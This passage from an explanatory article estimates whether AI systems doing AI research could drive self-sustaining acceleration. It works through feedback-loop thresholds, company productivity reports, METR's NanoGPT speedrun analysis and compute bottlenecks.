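| Double compute only | 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Double efficiency only | 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |

The formulas give different results only in the last row. AI's history resembles the second row, since algorithms and compute have grown together, so it provides little help in choosing between the formulas. But the last row is the case that would matter if chips ran short and companies had to rely on better ideas.

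A more hopeful explanation for the pattern is that developers may have found methods that work best on large models because they knew large models were coming. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for improvements that work without more of it, though nobody knows how many such improvements exist.

### When AI does the research

AI systems could supply the research input that companies can no longer get by hiring. Their work counts as part of S in the idea production function. Unlike human research, it can grow when companies buy more chips, and each chip does more useful work as AI improves. More research then produces better AI, which does more research.

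Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would become strong enough to keep accelerating without additional people or chips. The answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- **The return to research**, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research input. They use 1, since both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability**. They use 6.5, which is the number of points that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
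- **The effect of capability on research**, meaning the proportional increase in total research effort from one more index point.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three values is greater than 1. With the first two fixed, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15 per cent more productive.

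Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped engineers up at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high.

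A loop below the threshold can still more than double the effect of a boost to research. At 9 per cent a point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. If a company adds 10 per cent more human research effort, the better AI eventually contributes another 5.6 per cent, which leads to a further 3.2 per cent, and so on. The increases shrink until the effect runs out, at a total of about 23 per cent.

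The verdict is sensitive to the value for algorithmic progress. If research input triples each year, the other estimates in the table of algorithmic progress give very different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 per cent would be enough, and self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. But technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even the top of that range, a doubling over 16 points, is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold in every row. The calculation therefore cannot show whether AI research has crossed the threshold.

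A different way to estimate the effect of capability gives a less dramatic result. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labour as the compute spent running models, adjusted for how good the models are. Older studies imply that one extra index point has about the same effect as increasing that compute by 16 to 35 per cent. Even at the top of this range, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI for the loop to reach the threshold, and no company has published the share it spends.

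In a research note, two of the paper's economists call its calibration "very loose" (METR, 2026). They consider the effect of capability on research the most uncertain link and expect it to strengthen as models improve. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What companies report

The best evidence about that link comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that produced short snippets of code gave way to agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of the company's coding tool, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

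Code output is a weak measure of research. Suppose programming takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else stays the same. Work that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 40/8, or 65 hours, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as productive. Even instant programming would only raise this to 1.7 times. Longer code is also not necessarily better, and an agent may write 500 lines where a person would have written 50.

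Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is closer to the evidence needed for the economic models. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so in 50 per cent. This suggests that AI is beginning to help decide what to try, which faster programming cannot do. But Anthropic chose the cases and evaluated its own models.

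OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. The share of its research compute used to run coding models internally rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

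Spending is an input to research, not a measure of its output. A researcher may spend $600 a day on agents because they are very productive, or because they are cheap enough to use on ideas that probably won't work. Naam compared forecasts with company data and found that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than one would expect from METR's trend, which is a reason for caution here. If most of the remaining work consists of longer and less clearly defined tasks, usage could multiply while research speeds up only modestly.

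The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible, provides one of the few outside checks. According to The Decoder, METR analysed 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. Estimates from interviews with two leading participants and from an AI model were both roughly 16 hours of human effort for each 1 per cent of speed-up, or about 5,600 hours in all, most of them spent on ideas that failed.

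METR then gave six AI models a heavily optimised version of the program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. The models improved it only slightly. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because people had already made the easier improvements, but a company that wants AI to advance the frontier faces the same difficulty.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks

The benefit of a large supply of AI researchers depends on how much compute they have for experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour but no more compute. If labour has an exponent of one third, as the cost estimate suggests, output rises by 100^(1/3), or about 4.6 times. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, output stops rising once the existing chips are busy. Better researchers could still choose better experiments, so the actual increase may fall between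 these two results, but nobody has measured where.

Uneven progress creates a similar limit. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI research makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Further work on the improved process barely helps until someone improves the other one. Some parts can also improve only so far. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at best double its speed.

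Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as making a model run faster. They expect it to help less with choosing a new network design, because testing one is slow and expensive. This could produce a burst of progress that fades when the easily checked improvements run out. It could also make AI much better at AI research without making it much better at other work, though a system built for a narrow purpose might discover something of general use.

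The assumed shape of the equation matters most when research input grows far beyond the historical data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a ten-million-fold increase in research effort over a decade. With an exponent of 0.75, technological growth would be about 180,000 times as fast, before ideas get harder to find. The paper also tries an equation in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort, on the grounds that some experiments have to wait for earlier ones to finish. The two equations give the same result for a small increase in research today, but in the logarithmic version a ten-million-fold increase makes growth only about 13 times as fast.

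AI companies could narrow this uncertainty by running experiments on their own research teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would at least provide separate estimates for researchers and compute, which have always grown together.
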